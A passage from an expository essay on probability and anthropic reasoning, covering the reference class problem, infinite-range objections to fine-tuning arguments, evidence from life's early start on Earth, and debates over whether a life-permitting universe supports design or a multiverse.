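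The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar complaint about probability in an 1878 essay, available on Project Gutenberg. He wrote that we could discuss the probability of one arrangement of nature or another if universes were "as plenty as blackberries", because we could then shake some in a bag, draw a sample and count how many had each arrangement. In *Inductive Reasoning*, Peirce adds that you can ask how probable it is that the next chemical element discovered will have an atomic weight above a hundred. But you can't ask how probable it was that gravity would follow an inverse-square law until you can make sense of statistics about possible universes.

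### Which class does a case belong to?

Even when there are plenty of similar cases, someone has to decide which ones to use for comparison. Suppose that 60 per cent of sixty-year-olds live to eighty, but 70 per cent of those who cycle and 45 per cent of those with high blood pressure do. A sixty-year-old cyclist with high blood pressure belongs to all three groups, and to countless others, each with its own frequency, so it is unclear which frequency gives her probability of living to eighty. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

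The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't always pick out one class, because there may be good figures for cyclists and for people with high blood pressure but none for cyclists with high blood pressure. If you keep narrowing the class, it will eventually contain only her, and the frequency within it will be either 0 or 100 per cent.

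According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can use large amounts of data to greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, such as an insurer. The same tools can't solve the problem for one individual.

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every major account of what probability is, including those that don't seem to involve counting. A useful test is a coin that somebody mints, tosses once and then melts down. What could it mean to say that the toss had a 1/2 probability of landing heads?

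If probability is the frequency of an outcome among actual cases, a single coin toss has a probability of heads only as a member of a class of tosses. If it is the only toss in the class, the frequency of heads is 1 or 0. We can instead imagine how often the coin would land heads in an endless series of tosses, but nobody can observe that series, and we have to decide which imaginary tosses belong in it.

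Karl Popper proposed that probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce certain results. The melted coin could have had such a tendency even though nobody tossed it again, so this account doesn't require other cases to exist. But we believe the tendency was 1/2 because of what we know about other coins. We also have to specify the set-up, because a toss by hand may have a propensity of 1/2 to land heads, while a toss with exactly this speed and spin may have been bound to land heads. Hájek sees this as the reference class problem again.

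Propensities are even harder to apply to the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* explains that, on the standard view, the laws and constants define what is physically possible. The actual constants therefore have a physical probability of 1, and any others have a probability of 0. That would change if some random process in the early universe had fixed the constants, but people who argue about fine-tuning don't usually assume such a process.

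Interpreting probability as a degree of belief works best for a case like this. You can be 50 per cent confident that the melted coin landed heads without counting anything, provided your degrees of belief are consistent with one another. But consistency rules out very little. Someone who is 99 per cent confident of heads and 1 per cent confident of tails is also consistent. To call that person unreasonable, we need a rule that connects beliefs to evidence, and the obvious one, matching beliefs to known frequencies, requires a class of similar cases.

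Without a comparison class, a probability for a single case can only be a degree of belief, and it is only as good as the reasons for it. The universe poses a further problem because we already know that it contains life. To call life-friendly conditions improbable, we have to set that knowledge aside and ask what we should have expected without it, as the prisoner did after surviving the firing squad.

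### A range with no end

The traditional way to form an expectation without data is the principle of indifference, under which you treat possibilities as equally probable if you have no reason to favour any of them. According to *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021), the principle tacitly assumes that the range of possibilities is finite.

This matters for fine-tuning, the finding that life would be impossible if certain constants had differed slightly. In *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument* (2001), McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup dispute the inference that a constant is unlikely to permit life because the range of values that do so is narrow. In *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2003), the philosopher Alexander Pruss explains their objection with an imaginary constant, K. Its value is 12.4, and life is possible only if K is between 8.0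 and 20.2.

If K had to be between 0 and 1,000,000, the principle of indifference would give a clear answer. The range that allows life is 12.2 units long, so the probability of landing in it is 12.2/1,000,000, or about 1 in 82,000. But suppose that K could be any positive number. Let p be the probability that it is between 0 and 1. If the probability is spread evenly, K must be just as likely to fall between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on forever. Since K must fall somewhere, these probabilities have to satisfy

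p + p + p + … = 1

Probability cannot be spread evenly over an infinite range. Each band of equal width would have the same probability p, and the total would have to be 1. But if p is 0, the total is 0, and if p is more than 0, the total is infinite. So the claim that K was unlikely to land in its narrow band has no clear meaning.

We could try to get around this by using a finite range and letting it grow. The probability that K allows life is 1.22 per cent if the upper limit is 1,000 and 0.00122 per cent if it is 1,000,000, and it approaches 0 as the limit rises. But the same thing happens to every finite band, however wide. If life were possible for any K between 0.0000000001 and 10,000,000,000, the probability would also approach 0, although few people would find it remarkable that K fell within it. McGrew and colleagues think that an argument that works equally well for this "coarse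 tuning" can't be a good one. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005) raise similar difficulties in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* and conclude that a finely tuned universe need not be improbable.

### Replies to the infinite-range objection

Pruss accepts the consequence that others find absurd, and defends the coarse-tuning argument. He asks you to imagine that a bomb will explode somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place more likely than any other. No probability distribution describes this, for the same reason as with K, but you would be foolish to worry that the bomb will explode near you.

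Pruss supports this with a bet. You win a dollar unless the bomb explodes within a thousand miles of the Earth, in which case you lose a hundred. Before you decide, somebody will tell you whether the explosion will be within 10¹⁰⁰ miles. If it will be, an ordinary calculation over a finite space shows that the bet is excellent. If it won't be, you are certain to win. You should take the bet in either case, so you might as well take it without being told. He concludes that we can reason sensibly about infinite ranges even where the standard theory of probability doesn't apply.

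This way of reasoning can go badly wrong, however. Suppose you and a friend each draw a ticket from an endless lottery in which no number is more likely than any other. Whatever your number is, only finitely many numbers are lower and infinitely many are higher, so you should bet heavily that your friend's is higher. Since you would make this bet whatever your number was, you might as well make it before looking. But your friend can reason the same way, and you can't both be right.

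Pruss's reply also makes the evidence suspiciously strong. If chance gives life a probability smaller than any positive number, then the likelihood ratio in favor of any rival hypothesis that gives life an ordinary positive probability is infinite, and it outweighs the rival's prior improbability, however great. Pruss admits at the end of his paper that the objection may point to a more serious one that he can't yet answer.

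Another reply is to keep the range finite. The philosopher Robin Collins suggests comparing the life-permitting values only with those for which we can work out whether life would be possible. This gives a definite probability, but that probability depends on how much physics we know. If physicists learned to calculate what happens for values of K up to 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the same life-permitting band would become a thousand times less probable.

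A finite range doesn't remove the difficulty, because there are many ways to spread belief evenly over it. Suppose K must be between 1 and 1,000. Physicists could equally well write their laws using 1/K, just as we can describe a wave by its frequency or by the time between its peaks. Spreading belief evenly over K gives different probabilities from spreading it evenly over 1/K.

| What is equally probable | Probability that K is between 8.0 and 20.2 |
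|---|---|
| Equal ranges of K | 1.2% |
| Equal ranges of 1/K | 7.6% |
| Equal ratios, so 1 to 10 is as probable as 10 to 100 | 13.4% |

Peirce had complained about this in the same essay. If an urn holds two balls, each black or white, you might treat zero, one and two white balls as equally probable. After drawing a white ball, you should expect the other to be white with probability 2/3, which is the result given by Laplace's rule of succession. But you could also treat the four arrangements white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black as equally probable, and then the other ball is white with probability 1/2 whatever colour you draw. If you know nothing about how the urn was filled, you have no reason to prefer one way of counting to the other.

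We might also drop the even spread altogether. A bell curve covers an infinite range, yet its probabilities add up to 1. According to *Size does not matter* (2022), a small interval can then have a high probability and a large one a low probability. If K followed a bell curve with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 3, it would fall in the band that allows life about 96 per cent of the time. It would exceed 30 less than once in ten million times, although the range above 30 is infinitely long. We can then assign probabilities again, but critics reply that the choice of curve is arbitrary without a reason to prefer one over another.

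Physicists sometimes do have a reason to treat some values as more probable than others. The energy of empty space, which the cosmological constant describes, should on theoretical grounds be at least 10⁵⁰ times larger than it is. Galaxies could not have formed if it were more than a few powers of ten larger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such considerations don't determine an exact distribution, but any distribution consistent with them will make life-friendly conditions very improbable. Isaacs and colleagues are willing to follow physicists in making such probability claims.

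This reply is better than any general rule about ignorance, because the expectation comes from theories that physicists have tested in other ways. But the expectation was wrong about the only universe we can observe. Either we got lucky or the theory is incomplete, and a future theory might make the observed value unsurprising.

### Life on one planet

The origin of life is an easier case. We know of life only on Earth, where all known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so we have one example of life starting. But the universe contains a vast number of other planets, and astronomers may one day find out how many of them have life.

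The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago. Some fossil microbes are nearly 3.5 billion years old, and some researchers interpret carbon in a crystal 4.1 billion years old as a trace of life. This early start has persuaded many people that life begins easily wherever conditions are right.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began early enough to produce them. Suppose life takes four billion years to evolve into creatures that study fossils, and planets like ours stay habitable for 5.3 billion years. Then all such creatures will find that life on their planet began within its first 1.3 billion habitable years, even if life begins on only one planet in a trillion. This selection effect makes an early start weaker evidence that life begins easily.

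In 2012 the astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner worked out how much evidence remains. They assumed that life starts at random at a constant average rate, λ, measured in starts per billion years. Let t be the time by which life had begun on Earth and T the latest time at which it could have begun and still produced us, both counted from when the planet became habitable. Given that we are here, the probability of a start as early as ours is

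P(life by t | life by T) = (1 − e^(−λt)) / (1 − e^(−λT))

If λ is very large, this probability is close to 1. If λ is tiny, it is close to t/T, because a rare event that has to happen before a deadline is about equally likely to happen at any time before it. So an early start can favour a high rate over a low one by a factor of at most T/t. If life began within 0.2 billion years and had 3 billion years in which to begin, the limit is 15 to 1. If we can only be sure that it began within 0.8 billion years, and it had to begin within 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 to 1.

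The formula also gives almost the same answer for all very low rates. One start per hundred billion years and one per trillion trillion years both give a probability of nearly t/T, so the early start can't help us choose between them, and we have to rely on the prior.

Spiegel and Turner compared several priors, which correspond to the different ways of spreading belief over K. The table shows how three of them affect the probability that λ is above 1, meaning that life usually starts within about a billion years. The calculations use λ between 0.001 and 1,000, t = 0.2 and T = 3.

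| What is equally probable beforehand | Probability that λ is above 1, before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges of the rate | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Equal ratios of the rate | 50% | 91% |
| Equal ranges of the average waiting time | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The early start raises the probability in every row, but someone who began with the last prior should still be almost sure that life rarely starts. The middle row also assumes that λ is at least 0.001. If λ could be as low as 10⁻²², the probability would rise from 12 to 62 per cent. Spiegel and Turner concluded that the result depends mostly on the prior, and that life's early start is consistent with an arbitrarily low rate.

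### Kipping's odds

The astronomer David Kipping returned to the problem in 2020. Spiegel and Turner had chosen values for how long intelligence takes to evolve, but Kipping treated this as another unknown and estimated it from our late arrival in the Earth's habitable period. He found that the fossil microbes favour a fast start to life over a slow one by at least 2.8 to 1. If the disputed carbon is a trace of life, the odds rise to 8.7 to 1. He also found odds of 3 to 2 that the evolution of intelligence is rare.

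A simplified calculation gives the same odds for a fast start. Suppose that a planet is habitable for T billion years in all, and that life and intelligence both usually take much longer than that to appear. On the few planets where both happen in time, the chance that life began within the first t billion years is about 2t/T. It is twice the t/T for a single rare event because intelligence has to fit in afterwards, which pushes the start of life earlier. If life starts fast, it is almost certain to have begun by then, so

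likelihood ratio = T / 2t

With T at 5.3 billion years, the result is 2.8 for the microbes, which lived about 0.94 billion years after the oceans formed, and 8.7 for the carbon, which dates from about 0.3 billion years after they formed.

In 2024 a team of biologists used genetic differences between living organisms to estimate that their last common ancestor lived about 4.2 billion years ago. Life must have started before then. When Kipping put this date into his formula in 2025, the odds rose to 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians often take as the threshold for strong evidence. The odds stay above 10 to 1 even if the Earth is about to become uninhabitable.

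These odds depend heavily on the date of the ancestor. The team's range was roughly 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, and the later date would lower the odds to about 8.5 to 1. The odds also assume that intelligence required only one slow step after life began. Carter argued in 1983 that evolution must normally need more time than stars allow, since we arrived when much of the Sun's lifetime had passed. In 2008 he suggested that it might involve five or six improbable steps. If there were six, including the origin of life, the later steps would push life's beginning earlier still, so the 4.2-billion-year date would favour a fast start by only about 5 to 1.

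Another assumption is that the rate stays constant. If the chemistry that produces life existed only when Earth was young, life had to start early or not at all, and an early start would tell us little about how often life arises.

Kipping's odds are a likelihood ratio, so the probability that life starts fast still depends on the prior. At 13 to 1, an undecided person should become about 93 per cent confident of a fast start. A chemist who thought a slow start was a thousand times more probable, because nobody has made a living cell from simple chemicals, should raise the probability of a fast start from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. Spiegel and Turner's conclusion therefore still holds for anyone with a strong prior, though the newer date gives undecided people much better evidence than they had in 2012.

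A second origin of life would be far better evidence, as Spiegel and Turner pointed out. Carter's selection effect would not apply to life on Mars, for example, because we would be here whether or not it had begun there. Suppose that Mars was habitable for a billion years. At a rate of 0.001 per billion years, the chance that life started there was about 1 in 1,000, while at a rate of 10 it was practically certain. Finding Martian life would favour the higher rate by about 1,000 to 1, if biologists could rule out that meteorites had carried microbes between the planets.

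## Is a universe fit for life evidence of design or of many universes?

Finding life on Mars would tell us a lot about how easily life starts, but we can observe only one universe. It would have been lifeless if some of its constants had been slightly different. Bradley gives gravity as an example of this fine-tuning. If gravity had been a bit stronger, the universe would have collapsed moments after the Big Bang, and if it had been a bit weaker, everything would have flown apart too fast for molecules to form.

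The possible explanations are the same as for the stranger's coin. Our universe may suit life by luck. A designer may have arranged the constants so that life could exist, which is a kind of rigging. Or there may be a multiverse, with so many universes that some were bound to suit life. Most philosophers in this debate grant that the constants have probabilities, despite the infinite-range objection, and that a universe with random constants would almost certainly be lifeless, but they disagree about what follows.

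### Wheeler's universes and Carter's

Hacking used his story about the gambler and the double six to criticize an idea of the physicist John Wheeler. In Wheeler's picture, our universe is one of a long succession. Each one expands, collapses and gives way to another with new constants, so sooner or later one will be fit for life. Hacking objected that our Big Bang is like the roll the gambler watched, because earlier universes, however many there were, did not make ours any more likely to suit life.

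Hacking thought that Brandon Carter's version of the many-universes argument avoided the inverse gambler's fallacy. Carter had considered an ensemble in which all possible universes exist together. If they do, it follows logically that ours exists, and nobody has to infer many tries from one lucky result.

White argued in 2000 that the charge applies whether the universes exist one after another or all at once. Suppose each universe has a one in a million chance of suiting life. If there are ten million universes, at least one of them is practically certain to suit life, but the chance that ours does is still one in a million. Because we know that ours does, under the rule of total evidence we can't reason only from the fact that some universe does.

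Hacking's exemption works if no possible universe could have had different constants, because a complete set must then include ours as it is. If our universe could have had other constants, a complete set guarantees only that some universe suits life. Several philosophers later based a reply to White on the idea that our universe could not have had other constants.

### Why White allows design but not repetition

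A designer who wanted life could have acted on this universe, as a cheat loads the dice a gambler is watching. If such a designer would have given our universe a 1 in 10 chance of suiting life, compared with one in a million by luck, the likelihood ratio is 100,000 to 1 in favour of design, though design would still be improbable if its prior probability were low enough. Other universes don't raise the chance that ours suits life, so the likelihood ratio for a multiverse over a single universe is 1, which means that our universe's fitness for life doesn't favour either.

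White accepted that a multiverse could weaken the case for design, provided we had some independent reason to believe in it. As Friederich notes, White conceded that a designer who wanted intelligent life somewhere would have had little reason to put it in our universe. If there are a million universes and the designer picks one at random to make fit for life, ours has about a one in a million chance of being picked and another one in a million chance of suiting life by luck. Design therefore only doubles the probability that our universe suits life, and the ratio falls from 100,000 to about 2. The crowd weakened the case for an aimed bullet in the same way, although being hit was no evidence that there was a crowd.

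### Could we have lived in another universe?

White agreed that we could not have observed a universe without life, but thought this selection effect was not enough to rescue the argument for a multiverse. It would also have to be true that if some other universe had suited life, we would have lived there. He imagined that we had once been disembodied spirits, drifting from universe to universe in search of one to inhabit. More universes would then have given us more chances to exist. Since nothing like that happened, he compared us to the Jane who wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six.

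Bradley, Juhl, and Manson and Thrush see no good reason to deny that we could have lived in another universe. Bradley asks you to set aside the knowledge that you exist and consider what your existence required. It may have required a planet with water and a species with a certain history, or the particular matter in your brain. Bradley argues that another universe could have met any such conditions, so each extra universe raises the chance that you exist.

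White argued in 2000 that nothing links other universes to our existence. If there were enough universes, some would contain people indistinguishable from us, but those people would not be us. Bradley agrees that a perfect copy of you need not be you, but thinks his argument needs only that you yourself could have existed in a different universe. Even if nobody could have had different parents, as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued, your parents might have lived in another universe, and so might theirs.

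Bradley also argues that even if we could have lived only in this universe, its existence would be evidence of many universes, because more universes would make it more likely that this one exists. In the same way, Jane had evidence of many rolls when the organisers fetched her. Friederich points out that White could object that we need to explain our universe's fitness for life, not its existence.

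Goff objects to Bradley's approach for two reasons. First, it makes evidence for a multiverse too easy to get. Any particular universe was unlikely to contain you, whatever its constants, so the argument would work just as well if every possible universe suited life. Second, there are infinitely many possible people, so the chance that you exist is 1/∞ whether there is one universe or a trillion.

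The second complaint is weaker than it looks. Suppose there are M possible people and each universe contains exactly one of them, with no repeats. Your chance of existing is 1/M with one universe and n/M with n universes, so n universes make your existence n times as likely, however large M is. Similarly, someone with ten lottery tickets is ten times as likely to win as someone with one, however many tickets the lottery sells. The first complaint doesn't rely on infinity, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants the evidence to come from fine-tuning.

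### Could our universe have been different?

Rodney Holder replied to White in 2002 that our universe has its constants by definition. If so, a universe with stronger gravity would not have been ours. The more universes there are, the more likely it is that one has exactly our constants, and that universe would be ours. Manson and Thrush argued more cautiously that Hacking and White had simply assumed that our universe could have been different. Juhl and Graham Oppy argued that a multiverse gains support whichever view is right. Boyce, in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, traces the disagreement to disputed assumptions about which properties universes and people have essentially.

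Goff thinks Holder confused how we pick something out with what it is. We pick out water as the colourless liquid that falls from the sky, but water could exist without falling from the sky. We can likewise pick out our universe by pointing at our surroundings, which leaves open whether it could have had other constants. He adds that Holder's reasoning has little to do with life. It would make the existence of a particular lifeless universe just as good evidence for a multiverse, because more universes would make its combination of constants more likely too.

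To decide whether our universe could have been different, Goff looks at the multiverse that physicists most often use to explain fine-tuning, which combines eternal inflation with string theory. According to eternal inflation, space as a whole keeps expanding exponentially, but the expansion slows in some regions, which become separate "bubble" universes like ours. According to string theory, everything consists of tiny strings, whose vibrations depend on extra dimensions curled up too small to see. These dimensions have about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible shapes, each with its own particles and forces. If random processes during inflation set the shape in each region, different bubbles would have different constants.

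Goff argues that a bubble's identity in this theory most plausibly depends on the region of space it came from, as a person's identity depends on a particular egg and sperm. Our region might easily have ended up with another shape, and it would still have become our universe, but without life. On this view, our universe's constants were set by chance, as White assumed. Oppy himself allowed that the charge of fallacy is correct if a random event early in our universe's history fixed its constants.

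A bubble's constants alone can't make it the universe it is, because then two bubbles in different places with the same physics would be one universe. Goff finds it artificial to say that both the place and the constants matter, because the region of space would then have to give rise to a new object when its constants settled, instead of developing as an embryo grows into an adult. His argument applies only to this kind of multiverse and doesn't rule out others, such as one in which every possible set of constants necessarily exists.

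### The doctor who rolled dice

In White's stories Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we did not exist before our universe got its constants. Goff says that many people have raised this difference with him, and he answers with a new story. Jane, who was conceived through fertility treatment, discovers that the doctor had a nervous breakdown and rolled a pair of dice, intending to fertilise the egg only on a double six. She concludes that many other doctors must have done the same with other eggs.

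Jane is wrong, because what other doctors did had no effect on her doctor's dice. She could not have observed any other result, and she did not exist before the roll, but neither fact supports her conclusion.

People often respond by changing the story so that the doctor may have rolled many times for the same egg. Jane would then be right to infer many rolls, since each gave her another chance to exist. Goff agrees, but says this would be like our own universe having many attempts at getting its constants. In a multiverse, many universes instead get one attempt each, like many doctors with one egg each.

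The story answers the worry about Jane existing beforehand. It is less effective against Bradley, because we all take for granted that Jane could not have come from another couple's egg, whereas he and White disagree about whether we could have come from another universe.

### Three rules for black and white rooms

Isaacs and colleagues doubt that more analogies will settle the matter. They propose starting instead from general rules for self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when you are. They think our evidence is best stated as "I am in a universe that contains fine-tuned life". Nobody has found a rule for such evidence that satisfies everyone, so they compare three.

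Their example has three possible worlds, each with a prior probability of 1/3. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out world 2. How probable are the other two?

Under *compartmentalized conditionalization*, you update as if you had learned only that somebody is in a black room. That is true in worlds 1 and 3, which were equally probable beforehand, so each now has probability 1/2.

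*Self-indication* gives each person the full probability of their world, so everybody starts with 1/3. You then cross out the people in white rooms. World 1 has one person left and world 3 has two, so the probabilities of these worlds are 1/3 and 2/3.

*Self-sampling* divides each world's probability equally among all its people before crossing anybody out. The person in world 1 gets 1/3, and each person in world 3 gets 1/9. After you cross out the people in white rooms, world 1 has 3/9 and world 3 has 2/9, so their probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5.

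| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Self-sampling | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

Compartmentalized conditionalization depends on whether anyone has your evidence, self-indication on how many people have it, and self-sampling on what share of the population has it. Each rule gives an answer that is hard to accept in at least one case.

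Suppose a coin toss decides what three people see. On heads, one sees a red light and two see green. On tails, two see red and one sees green. If you see red, tails surely becomes twice as probable as heads. But compartmentalized conditionalization leaves the odds even, because somebody was certain to see red either way.

Self-indication gives the right answer in the lights example, but it also favours any hypothesis on which more people exist, merely because you exist. If one theory implies a trillion times as many people like you as another does, self-indication multiplies its odds against the other by a trillion before anyone has done an experiment.

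Self-sampling leads to the Doomsday argument, which resembles Gott's rule. In one example, a device has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity in the year 2200. If it fails, humanity will spread through space for a billion years, and a billion times as many people will live. You would be a far larger share of the people who ever live if the device worked, so self-sampling turns odds of a million to one against destruction into a thousand to one in favour. Self-sampling also requires deciding who counts as an observer, and counting ants or supercomputers would change the answer.

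The best-known puzzle of this kind is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget any earlier waking. When she wakes, how probable is heads? Self-indication gives 1/3, because tails produces twice as many wakings, while the other two rules give 1/2. In *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, Bradley (2012) defends 1/2 and argues that selection effects, not self-location, cause the trouble both here and in fine-tuning. But he now defines a biased procedure as one that is certain to find a thing of the right kind if there is one. Applied to universes, this means that if any universe suits life, we find ourselves in one that does, which White denied.

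### What the rules imply for a multiverse

Isaacs and colleagues then treat the rooms as universes. There is one universe with probability 2/3, or four with probability 1/3. Each universe is black, white, red or green with equal probability, and contains at most one person. You find yourself in a black one. The table shows how much this observation multiplies the odds of four universes against one, first if every universe is certain to contain a person and then if each has a 1 in 10 chance of containing one.

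| Rule | Everyone-inhabited case | 1 in 10 case | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 2.73 | 3.85 | [1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ] / pq |
| Self-indication | 4 | 4 | n |
| Self-sampling | 1 | 3.44 | [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p |

Here n is the number of universes in the multiverse, p is the chance that a universe has an inhabitant, and q is the chance that the inhabitant has evidence like yours, which is 1/4 for black.

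All three rules favour the multiverse when life is rare, raising its probability from 33 per cent to between 63 and 67 per cent. They differ on whether the rarity of life matters, and under self-indication it doesn't. White had argued that under such a rule the need for fine-tuning should even weaken the case for a multiverse, because a multiverse would then contain fewer people. Isaacs and colleagues reply that a single universe would also be less likely to contain anyone, and that the two effects cancel. They agree with White that self-indication doesn't give a real fine-tuning argument, since life that arose easily would support a multiverse just as strongly.

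Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems that make it unlikely that a better rule would support Hacking and White's view. They assume that each universe gets its character independently, with the same chances however many others there are. They also assume that exact copies of a universe give their inhabitants the same evidence, that a probability shouldn't change because of differences that nobody's evidence reflects, and that you know somebody exists. By the first theorem, fine-tuned life then supports n universes over one whenever n is less than 1/p, where p is the chance that a universe suits life. If p is one in a million, this covers any multiverse of up to 999,999 universes.

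Comparing one universe with two shows how the proof works. Suppose p is 1/10 and exactly one universe is inhabited. The chance of this is 0.1 if there is one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if there are two. Your evidence would be the same whether or not an empty universe also exists, because nobody would be in it to notice anything, so the ratio doesn't change. If there is only one universe, exactly one is inhabited, because you are in it. If there are two, both may be inhabited, which can only make two more probable. The evidence therefore favours two universes by at least 1.8 to 1.

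The second theorem covers a multiverse of any finite size, but it further assumes that your evidence would not favour a single universe over many if every universe were sure to have inhabitants. Self-sampling can violate this assumption if our universe turns out to have unusually few inhabitants. Isaacs and colleagues point out that Hacking and White can hardly reject the assumption, because they hold that a double six is no evidence of many rolls. If that is right, a double six is surely no evidence of a single roll when every roll is a double six.

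The theorems concern only whether the evidence makes a multiverse more or less likely, so they don't show that one exists. Isaacs and colleagues admit that the theorems' assumptions also exclude some serious possibilities. For example, if a God insisted on life in at least one universe but didn't care which, any given universe would be less likely to contain life if it were one of many than if it were the only one.

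### Why a history book would count too

The same reasoning turns ordinary experience into evidence for a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues take an example from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library containing every possible 410-page book. Suppose there is either one universe or 10¹⁰⁰, and the multiverse starts with a probability of one in a million. You read one of the library's books of gibberish. It is extremely unlikely that anybody would ever read that particular string of letters, but it is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes. If your evidence is only that somebody reads it, the odds become about 10⁹⁴ to 1 in favour of the multiverse.

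If a universe fit for life is evidence for many universes, then the exact wording of a history of the Napoleonic wars, or the details of a sandwich, would be almost as good evidence, since a single universe is very unlikely to contain exactly those things. Evidence of this kind can only favor many universes, because we can observe that something exists somewhere but not that it exists nowhere. For example, we can't learn by looking that no universe contains a blue horse.

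Hacking and White could say that this proves their point, because you know that you read the book, not just that somebody did. Isaacs and colleagues take this suggestion seriously but find that it depends on which rule you use. Compartmentalized conditionalization gives the multiverse more support the more detailed your experience is. Self-indication ignores the details but still multiplies the odds of a multiverse by the number of universes. Only self-sampling avoids both effects, because a multiverse with more readers of your book also has more people who read something else. However, self-sampling still favours a multiverse if life is rare.

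Anyone who finds it absurd that a sandwich could settle a question in cosmology has a reason to prefer self-sampling, but must then deal with the Doomsday argument. Isaacs and colleagues are also uneasy about the sandwich result, but they don't treat its oddity as decisive.

### What did you know before the dice landed?

*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* defends White against these objections by arguing that we should take this universe's existence for granted before asking what the fine-tuning of its constants adds. Otherwise, we may credit fine-tuning with support that comes from the universe's mere existence.

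In the paper's example, a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of two rooms exists. Each existing room has a sleeper, who wakes only if a pair of dice lands on double six. Jane wakes and doesn't know which room she is in. The chance that both rooms exist starts at 1/4. Given that her room exists, it rises to 1/2, because the other room depends on its own coin. Under a rule that generalises self-indication, it stays at 1/2 when she wakes to a double six. So the existence of her room is evidence for another room, but the double six adds no further evidence.

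Under the other two rules, Jane ends up at 71/143, or 49.7 per cent, which is slightly below 1/2. If sleepers always woke, she would end up at 1/3. The paper concludes that Jane's knowledge that she is this particular person counts against a second room, because two rooms would probably hold more people she might have been. The need for a double six only weakens that effect. But if she had started from the weaker fact that some room exists, she would have begun with a probability of 1/3 that both rooms exist. That probability would stay the same if sleepers always woke, but needing a double six would raise it to 49.7 per cent. This multiplies the odds by 1.97, the same factor by which Bradley's urn supported two balls when the chance of a small ball was 1 in 36. The rarity of waking therefore matters under these rules, but whether we call its effect support for a second room or only a smaller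 loss depends on where we start.

It is hard to say which starting point is right, since nobody has ever known that this universe exists without also knowing that it contains life. Saad's *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* defends the multiverse by distinguishing ideal from non-ideal evidential support. Boyce's *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse* (2025), a physics conference abstract, challenges the analogies that philosophers use to show that a selection effect makes the inference to a multiverse sound.

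### Could fine-tuning count against a multiverse?

If White is right that other universes don't affect our universe's chance of suiting life by luck, Boyce and Swenson argue in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse*, then fine-tuning tends to support a single universe. They reason that a designer who wants life somewhere has to put it here if this is the only universe, but could put it elsewhere if there are many.

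Imagine that there are either one or ten universes, and that a designer, if there is one, makes exactly one universe fit for life and doesn't care which. Say that the probability of a designer is 1/2 in either case, and that luck alone gives a universe a one in a million chance. The probability that ours suits life is then

P(ours suits life | one universe) ≈ ½ × 1 = 0.5

P(ours suits life | ten universes) ≈ ½ × 1/10 = 0.05

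The evidence favours one universe by 10 to 1. If the probability of a designer were 1 in 100, the two probabilities being compared would both be fifty times smaller, and the ratio would still be about 10. The ratio approaches 1 only when a designer is so improbable that luck becomes the better explanation, and it reaches 1 for someone who gives design zero probability.

The philosopher Michael Rota argues that God would want a good share of universes to contain life, as there would be little reason to create many lifeless ones. Boyce and Swenson reply that our own universe doesn't look as if its creator wanted life everywhere. Most of it is hostile to life, and searches of nearby galaxies for advanced civilisations have found none. They accept that physics may require a large, mostly empty universe, but say that similar constraints could apply to a multiverse. Their argument needs only some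 chance that a designer would favour life in other universes over life in this one.

It also requires the probability of a designer to be the same whether there is one universe or many. If a designer would be likely to make many universes, the result can reverse. Suppose that the probability of a designer is 50 per cent if there are ten universes and 1 per cent if there is one. The chance that ours suits life is then about 0.05 with ten universes and 0.01 with one, which favours ten by 5 to 1. Boyce and Swenson call such support indirect, because fine-tuning supports a designer, who in turn makes many universes more likely. They hold the probability of a designer fixed to isolate the direct effect of fine-tuning.

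Their conclusion implies that people who accept White's argument and believe in a designer can't treat the number of universes as irrelevant. It doesn't contradict the theorems of Isaacs and colleagues, which assume that a universe's chance of being fit for life never depends on how many others there are.

### A planet fit for life

Friederich offers the Earth as a closer analogy to the universe than dice or urns. Life could not have evolved here if the planet's mass, its distance from the Sun or its supply of certain chemical elements had been very different. But few people find this mysterious, and nobody is looking for a law of physics that makes planets fit for life. There are enormous numbers of planets, so some were bound to be suitable, and we could only have appeared on one of those.

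If that reasoning is sound, it seems that someone who knew of no other planets could have inferred their existence from the Earth's suitability for life. Manson and Thrush thought this showed that White's objection was mistaken, because the matching objection about "this planet" clearly fails. Friederich is less sure. A defender of White can say that the Earth was lucky, and that other planets don't explain why this one suits life. On that view, someone who inferred other planets from the Earth alone would be committing the inverse gambler's fallacy.

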